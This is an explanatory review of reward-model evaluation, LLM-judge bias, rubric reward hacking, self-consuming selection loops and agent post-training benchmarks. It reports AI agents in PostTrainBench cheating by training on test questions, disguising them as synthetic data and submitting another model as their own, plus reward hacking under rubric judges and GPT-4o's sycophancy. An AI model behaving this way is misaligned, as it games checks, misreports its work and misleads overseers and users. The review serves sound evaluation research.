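A high rank on RewardBench 2 is good evidence that a reward model will work well for one use, best-of-N selection, where it picks the best of N answers, as in rejection sampling. Malik and colleagues used a version of Tülu 3 8B to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to select one. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the selected answers.

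### When the reward model has a different base

The results were very different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows four of the reward models, each built by adding further training to an existing language model, its base:

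| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The second and third reward models used the same preference data and training settings but different base models. The one built on Llama scored higher on RewardBench 2 and picked better answers, yet barely improved the model trained with it. The first reward model scored much lower but did about as well as the second.

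The three weakest of the 17 reward models, all with scores below 45, gave poor results when used for training, so the benchmark can identify a very bad reward model. Across the other 14, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-16 results but −0.72 with results after PPO, calculated from the reported figures. The negative correlation shouldn't be read as an estimate for reward models in general, because Malik and colleagues assembled this set to include mismatched bases and data.

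Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model, so different post-training was enough to cause the problem. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model, but they don't show that this explains the poor results. They advise applying the recipe of a high-ranking reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the high-ranking one.

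The reward model in the fourth row was trained on the Skywork collection, whose developers had selected its 80,000 preferences to produce high scores on existing reward-model benchmarks. It scored 88.3 on the original RewardBench, about ten points more than similar models trained on Tülu data, but gave worse results when used for PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute the worse results to the prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tülu collection. Tuning to the benchmark could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

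*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results from reinforcement learning.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores highest, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the model being trained is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly.

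Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt and gives each with probability 1/3. Two reward models score them:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B puts the poor answer above the fair one and so gets only two pairs right. The basic training rule changes each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to

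probability × (score − average score).

For the good answer, this is 1/3 × (0.52 − 0.51), or about 0.003, under A and 1/3 × (1.0 − 0.4), or 0.2, under B. After one step of size 1, the probability of the good answer rises from 33.3% to 33.4% under A and to 40.3% under B. The average true reward rises from 0.400 to 0.401 under A and to 0.461 under B, so the gain is about 54 times as large under B.

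Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't help with a reward model whose scores vary widely over answers the trained model almost never writes and hardly at all over the likely ones. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale and measured the variance of the scores over the trained model's own answers. They prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

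They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with an existing reward model standing in for true human preferences. They made one of the six training reward models by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the others, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.40 with accuracy. A measure that combined the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are only illustrative, because there were just six reward models and one was built to demonstrate the effect.

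The variance of a reward model's scores depends on which answers the model being trained tends to write, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, the best reward model depended on the language model, which a single leaderboard ranking can't show.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes matter. B's mistake in the example is what they call benign, because both misplaced answers score below the average and training makes both less likely anyway. Some errors even help, because training can get stuck on a mediocre answer that the model often writes, and a reward model that scores this answer too low steers the model away from it. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually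 predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some imperfect reward models at first worked better than the true reward, but their benefits ran out sooner.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true, or "gold", scores. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

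They measured how far optimization had moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting version. For best-of-n selection they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, as in the RewardBench 2 experiment, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Even n = 60,000 gives only about 10. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score under best-of-n selection followed

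R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose its shape from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

The gold score may fall because the proxy becomes unreliable on unusual answers that it scores very highly. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, since selecting on a noisy score still raises quality somewhat, as in the earlier example of a grader that rewards length.

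Later work has changed parts of this account. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL formula gives an upper bound, not an exact value. For instance, if a model always writes the same answer, the KL divergence stays at zero however many copies the reward model chooses from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

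Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization has no more information to use and risks doing harm. In the simplest version of the formula, the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted far better than M, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost equally well. They haven't yet tested the rule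 with human preferences.

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers gives little information about which answers it would score highest. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. The paper concludes that such weaknesses mattered more than RewardBench scores. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark results to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, one copy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

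## One judge that selects the training examples and grades the result

A reward model's scores can keep rising while the model it trains gets worse, and developers find out only by running tests that don't depend on that reward model. They lose this protection if the same judge, or a closely related one, selects the training examples and then grades the finished model. A judge that overrates long answers will select too many of them for training, then score the model too highly for writing them.

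The earlier example of a grader that rewards length shows how much depends on who does the final grading. Keeping the top 10% of answers raised the grader's score by 8.8 points, of which 3.2 were quality and 5.6 were length. Suppose a model learns to write answers like the ones kept, and another judge grades it. That judge has an equally large bias of its own, which has a correlation of ρ with the first judge's bias. On average it will report a gain of

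3.2 + 5.6 × ρ.

If the same judge selects the training examples and grades the result, ρ is 1 and the reported gain is 8.8 points. A separate grader whose bias is unrelated to the selecting judge's would report the true gain of 3.2 points, and one with ρ = 0.5 would report 6.0, almost twice the true gain. Adding test questions doesn't correct this, because a shared bias doesn't average out the way random error does.

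### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect when the judge is related to the teacher in one of three ways: they are the same model, one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the trained models against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

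The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. For each student, it calculates how far the first rate is above the average of the two, as a percentage of that average, and then averages the results for both students. If two students are equally good but each teacher picks its own student 62% of the time, each student wins 62% of the time with one judge and 38% with the other, so the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

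| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores in the first two rows are large enough that the winner of an even match would depend on which teacher is judging. The scores near zero are harder to interpret because the measure only detects differences between two judges. It would be zero for two fair judges and also for two judges with the same bias.

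Judges more closely related to the teacher caused more leakage. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged, 8.9% with close siblings such as GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% with more distant relatives such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The bias persisted when the students wrote training data for new students, with the original teachers' score still at 19% to 22%.

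In all these tests, the judge or its relative had written the training answers. A judge that only chooses among answers seems to pass on its preferences less strongly. When Li and colleagues had each teacher pick the better of two answers and used the choices for preference training, the average score was only 5.2%. But a developer who keeps the best of many answers over several rounds selects much more strongly than a teacher who picks once between two.

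When judges disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, so the best evidence comes from comparing a judge's choices with people's. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 made more mistakes in the student model's favor than against it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points.

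The teachers could not recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. So the answers carry traces of the teacher, but asking a judge whether it recognizes its student's answers won't reveal the bias.

### Arena Learning

A developer can run into preference leakage by accident, by using GPT-4o for two jobs. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, gave one judge both jobs on purpose. They replaced Chatbot Arena's human voters with Llama-3-70B and used its verdicts to train a model called WizardLM-β:

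1. WizardLM-β and several stronger models answer the same instructions.
2. The judge compares the answers in pairs, giving each a score from 1 to 10. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favor one position.
3. Where WizardLM-β loses by a wide enough margin, the winning answer becomes a training example. Later stages train on pairs of winning and losing answers.
4. The improved model goes through the same steps with new instructions, for three rounds in all.

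The same judge also grades the test, WizardArena, which has 2,000 prompts. Luo and colleagues removed training instructions that closely resembled the test prompts, so leakage is not the main worry. But they also used WizardArena scores to choose opponents and to decide which version of the model entered the next round, so the test scores influenced the training they were meant to evaluate.

The 7-billion-parameter version of WizardLM-β rose from 871 points on WizardArena to 1214 after one round and 1274 after three. To validate the test, Luo and colleagues compared its ranking of well-known models with Chatbot Arena's human ranking and found a rank correlation of 99.2%. They also tried GPT-4 as the judge and got nearly the same order. Neither comparison included any version of WizardLM-β, which had no human rating. The judge's ranking therefore matched the human one for models that had not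 trained on its choices, which is much easier than matching human ratings of a model that had.

Other results suggest that a good part of the improvement was real. The model's average on four tests with answer keys, including MMLU and HellaSwag, rose from 57.8% to 68.1%, which a judge's preferences can't explain. Its ArenaHard score also rose, from 5.2 to 31.5. That test normally uses GPT-4 as its judge, which is somewhat reassuring, but Li and colleagues' near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama would also fit two model families with similar preferences. These figures don't show how many of the 403 points human voters would have confirmed.

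### Rubrics as rewards and as tests

Arena-style judges give one overall verdict, while a rubric lists separate criteria for each prompt and assigns points to each. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, 262 physicians developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets.

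*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of one rubric, for a user who asks how to fix their posture because their neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't mention the symptoms that call for a doctor. The score is the answer's total points divided by the sum of the positive point values. If these were the only criteria, an answer with only posture advice would score (9 − 5)/15, or 27%. Adding one sentence on texting and one on warning signs would raise the score to 100%.

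*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses this kind of score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and researchers soon used HealthBench for both training and testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of its conversations and tests on the other 1,000, while *MetaRubric* (2026) tests on a hard subset and trains on the rest. Both test on conversations the model didn't train on, but a model that has learned what rubric writers usually ask for will do well on those too. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model grades its own answers during training.

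In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked such gains with judges that weren't used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

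With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score climbed steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. One common error by GPT-4o-mini was crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

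But a better judge did not make the rubric a good measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. Given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%, rating the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and only 9% covered errors and things to avoid. An audit by unrelated judges will miss this kind of error if they all use the same rubric.

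Physicians might still agree with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that the panel agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as much as human graders usually agree with each other. But they didn't ask physicians to compare the trained model with the original, so the evidence against the trained model also comes from judge models.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with other models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench's hard subset. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. Because one score fell while the other rose, the divergence can't be explained by Claude being a consistently stricter judge. On science questions, the score Claude gave dropped 22 points from its peak.

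Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Models that exploited a bias did worse at the task they were trained on than models trained without it. Their scores on ArenaHard sometimes barely changed, perhaps because its judge also rewarded those habits.

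Rubric training doesn't always go wrong. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains that held up with two judges from other model families, neither of which saw the rubric. Those judges had a correct answer to compare with, which left less room for taste than there is in grading open-ended medical advice.

### What repeated selection does

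Selection can also repeat across generations of models, when outputs that people or judges liked become training data for the next model. For instance, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and a public dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens to models as this loop repeats.

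In their model, a generator produces K candidates, and a chooser picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward the chooser attaches to it. The next generator learns to reproduce the picks. Suppose x makes up a share p(x) of the current output. Among a large number of candidates, about K × p(x) are copies of x, and each copy has a chance of e^r(x) / (K × M) of being the pick, where M is the average of e^r over all outputs. Multiplying the two gives the new share:

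new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / M.

Each round therefore multiplies an output's share by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the shares add up to one.

Take two types of output that start out equally common, with a reward gap of ln 2. Since e^(ln 2) = 2, the favored type counts double in every round. Its odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, so its share goes

1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9.

After ten rounds, the other type makes up about one output in a thousand. With four candidates per pick, as on Midjourney, the change is a little slower, and the favored share is 63% after the first round.

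The calculation doesn't depend on why the judge prefers one type of answer. If the two types are equally good but the judge gives longer answers higher scores, its average score rises every round while quality stays the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop eventually keeps only the outputs with the highest reward. They also show that, with many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning on the reward r with a drift penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round.

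Fresh real data changes the result. Suppose half of each round's training data is real and contains the two types equally. If the favored type's current share is x, its next share is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2x/(1 + x).

Starting from 1/2, the favored type's share rises to 0.58, 0.62 and then 0.63, and settles at about 0.64. If only a tenth of the data is real, it settles at about 0.91. Real data keeps the less favored type from disappearing, but the model still produces too much of the favored type.

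Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but only if real data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, which is three quarters when K is 4. In an experiment with small images, they selected pictures using a classifier's confidence about their content as the reward. Some kinds of object crowded out others, although the reward was defined without reference to any particular kind. When two thirds of the training images were real, the kinds stayed about equally common and the average reward still rose.

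The theory assumes that the model learns its training data perfectly and that the chooser's preferences never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the second assumption and lets users' tastes shift along with what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data isn't enough when someone deliberately corrupts the selection.

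### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Users, like a judge model, can select the training examples. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

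The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new model. These tests also look at thumbs ratings, as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the model. User approval therefore helped train the model and then supported its release. An answer that pleases someone by agreeing with a bad idea can score well in both training and testing.

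OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

The ratings may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes only the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery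 they caused.

### The case for judges, and three remedies

Developers use judge models because they are fast and usually agree with people. Luo and colleagues estimate that a million simulated battles take nine days on 16 graphics processors, whereas Chatbot Arena needed about a year to collect as many human votes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites HealthBench's validation, in which GPT-4.1 graded individual criteria. GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded physicians' average agreement with one another in five of seven medical themes and was never in the bottom third.

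That is a good reason to let GPT-4.1 grade a model that hasn't trained on its scores, but a much weaker reason to use it as a reward. GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training the panel unanimously rejected most of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited. Training pushes the model toward answers that the judge wrongly credits, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate after training.

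The most common remedy is to test with unrelated judges. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and another for testing, but acknowledges that this doesn't remove overlap in the judges' pretraining. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a control judge from neither student's family, and flags a bias only if a judge favors the student from its own family clearly more than the control does.

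Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the worth of ten judges at 3.5 and finds that model family, prompt style and training seed don't explain the shared errors.

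Choosing a judge from another family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In the example at the start of this section, the true gain was 3.2 points and the training judge reported 8.8. If biases were correlated to the same degree as errors, which is only a guess, a judge from the same family would report 6.2 and one from another family 5.1. Using a judge from another family would therefore remove about two thirds of the inflation, which is worthwhile, but its score would still overstate the gain.

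Freezing the judge solves a narrower problem by keeping scores from different months comparable, unlike in Chatbot Arena, where voters became harder to please. But a judge that never changes still produces the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, and it gives training a fixed target. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Late in training on science questions, this raised Claude's average score from 50.4% to about 57%. The run that used every criterion had peaked earlier at 67.5%, so stopping early would have worked better. But a developer needs a second judge to find that peak, and using its scores to decide when to stop makes them part of the selection too.

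Human audits are the most direct check, because the disputed claim is usually that people would find the answers better. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained medical model on 86% of prompts with the rubric and on roughly 22% without it. Having physicians make just 100 comparisons would show which figure was closer to the truth, since the standard error would be at most five percentage points. People can also help correct the grading. Li and colleagues reduced GPT-4's 17.8-point bias to 7.3 by calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples, and *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training on physician-edited rubrics worked better than training on machine-written drafts.

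The value of a human audit depends on who does it and what they look for. Quick approval from ChatGPT's users supported the release of a model that flattered them. The expert testers spent longer with it and noticed that something was wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such qualitative signals, even when the A/B tests look good.

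## AI agents that train models against a benchmark

In the earlier cases, people chose the filter, the teacher or the judge, and they could stop if a result looked odd. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and work unattended for hours, now do some of this work. An agent can read a benchmark score, decide what data to train on next, train the model and read the new score in one night, without anyone checking whether the benchmark still measures what it did at the start.

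### Ten hours to raise one score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents train models against a benchmark. Each agent received a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. The four base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Five of the seven target benchmarks were AIME 2025 and GSM8K for mathematics, GPQA for science, HumanEval for short Python programs, and BFCL for function calling. The other two, a creative-writing part of ArenaHard and an easier version of HealthBench, were graded by a judge model.

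The rules forbid the agent from training on test questions, changing the scoring code or starting from any other model. It may do anything else, including running the target benchmark during the ten hours to check its progress.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to do well on HumanEval. It found a public set of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval's problems. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time. It then trained on 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 HumanEval problems. With about 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3% on 150 problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the agent had already tested its models on nearly the whole benchmark before the official scoring.

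The overall score is a weighted average over the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. A benchmark gets more weight if the official instruction-tuned models, which the developers released for general use, gained little on it over the base models. AIME therefore has three times the weight of BFCL. At launch in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, and the official models scored 51.1%.

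Part of that improvement is possible without training. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their score from 7.5% to 18.1%. The published scores and weights show that the agent's remaining lead of five points came entirely from BFCL, which tests function calling. Opus 4.6 reached 75.9% on it, while base models with examples in the prompt scored 1.7%. On the other six benchmarks combined, the agent did slightly worse than base models with examples.

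### What 89% on function calling shows

BFCL gives a model a request and a description of a function, such as one that looks up the weather, and the model has to write the function call with exactly the right values. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on it, while Google's instruction-tuned version scored 67%. An agent-trained version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the official release.

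Rank and colleagues take these results as evidence that agents can beat human engineers on narrow targets. They also point out that Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one score. The 22-point lead is therefore weak evidence about who is better at training models. A fair contest would give engineers the same target and the same ten hours. The comparison with SmolLM3 is somewhat fairer, because that model's developers did train it to use tools.

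The result does show that a high score on a single benchmark can take little compute. This training took at most ten GPU hours, while official post-training can take thousands. The score may not mean that the model got better at function calling in general, because the test used only one part of BFCL, made up of simple calls. Nobody reported how the agent's model did on the other parts, on another function-calling test or in ordinary conversation. A model trained this way might be a very poor chatbot. This is a reasonable worry because, in the web-text experiments, selecting text for HellaSwag alone halved a model's score on TriviaQA.

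New questions of the same kind would probably not show whether the model has improved at function calling more generally. In the study *soft contamination*, models trained on close paraphrases of benchmark questions gained up to 22 points on other questions from the same benchmark that they had never seen in any form. The gains typically didn't extend to related benchmarks. An auditor would therefore want a function-calling test written by other people, with different functions and longer tasks. But a company that only needs simple function calls may well be better off with the narrow model.

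The 89% was also unusual for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 30.8% on BFCL across all its runs, with a standard deviation of about 51 points. This was partly because the organizers had caught it training on test data in other BFCL runs and given those runs the base model's score.

Epoch AI describes the overall score as a measure of "broad post-training competence", which reasonably describes the agent. But the score combines 28 specialist models, each trained for one test, while the official models' 51.1% comes from four general models that were each given all seven tests. Even an agent that reached 51.1% would not have shown that it could build one model with all those abilities.

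### Scores by November 2026

Agents have improved quickly. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, and *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper on a team of cooperating agents, reports scores for newer ones. The underlying language models work through the programs Codex and Claude Code.

| Agent and underlying model | BFCL | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 85.0% | 51.1% |
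| TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 | 92.0% | 39.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K3 | 9.7% | 32.0% |
| AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 26.9% |

Progress is no longer confined to function calling. The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained averaged 69.5% on GSM8K and 64.0% on HumanEval, well above what base models score with examples in the prompt. But scores on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, are still a poor predictor of scores on the other benchmarks. AutoTrainess has the highest BFCL score in the table but the lowest overall score, while Kimi K3 failed almost completely at function calling and scored five points higher overall.

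Researchers have also begun to use scores to select training data for the agents. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected records of agents training models on many benchmarks and kept a run only if it closed more than half the gap between the base model's score and the official model's. If the base model scored 20% and the official one 80%, the agent's model had to beat 50%. They kept 350 runs and trained GLM-5.3 on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 36.6% to 45.6%, and to 48.2% when they left out steps that reviewers had marked as poor decisions. These scores cover six target tasks, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

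The gain is large, and reviewing individual steps makes sense because a run can mix good and bad decisions whatever its result. But GLM-5.3 reviewed its own decisions, voting three times on each, so its habitual mistakes could survive all three votes. The final score didn't come from those votes, which offers some protection, but the agent was selected for raising benchmark scores and may have improved only at that.

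### Training on the test questions

An agent under pressure to raise a score can break the rules to do it. Rank and colleagues had a second agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and look for test data or forbidden models. If it found a violation, they replaced the run's score with the base model's.

An extended set of runs produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs, about one run in seven, and eight of the 12 involved HumanEval. Some agents loaded test questions directly. Others put them among supposedly synthetic examples, used a public dataset that contained material derived from the test, or studied the model's failures on particular questions and wrote training data to match. One agent also submitted an official instruction-tuned model as its own after its training attempts failed.

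Not all of this looks deliberate. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not identify them as test questions. Other cases are harder to explain as accidents. In one, Opus 4.6 renamed functions from test problems but kept their logic and test cases.

The rule is also hard to apply in borderline cases. Agents are allowed to look at the questions and use the score to guide their work. An agent that sees its model fail at calls with dates and collects more examples with dates is doing what a sensible engineer would do. If it writes an example for each failed question, it has come close to copying the test. The judge has to decide where between these two cases practice becomes leakage.

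Opus 4.6 performed best and was flagged most often for cheating, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark with no flags, so the evidence for this pattern is weak. The counts also depend on the judge, which can miss violations or flag innocent runs, and which would not catch an agent that hides its sources well.

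### Leaks that post-training brings back

A judge that reads the agent's code cannot find test questions that were already in the base model's pretraining text. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how such contamination affects a model after further training on clean data.

Researchers continued pretraining four base models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens. They trained one copy of each model only on clean text. The other copy's training data also included the test questions and answers from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, each repeated five times within the first 2 billion tokens. The second copy's scores rose sharply, then fell as training continued, until the two copies scored about the same. A developer who tested them at that point would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

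Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both copies the same clean post-training, either imitation of worked answers or reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and the gap reopened. With one exception, the copy that had seen the test led by more than two points on the leaked benchmarks, and the lead reached four points for the smallest model.

Kocyigit and Yildirim used two other tests as audits. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and HumanEval tests the same kind of programming as MBPP. After imitation, the leak gave no extra advantage on either audit, so the added gain on the leaked tests was inflation. After reinforcement learning, the copy with the leak was also ahead on the audits, though by less than on the leaked tests. They suspect that the leaked items were good training material and had taught the model the exact prompt format of the test. The gap between gains on the leaked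 tests and gains on the audits grew with model size after imitation, but shrank with model size after reinforcement learning.

The effects are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly two points if their errors are independent. A single lead of two or three points would be weak evidence, and the finding is credible mainly because it repeats across models. The published error ranges also leave out differences between repeated training runs, and the claim about model size is based on only two sizes in each family.

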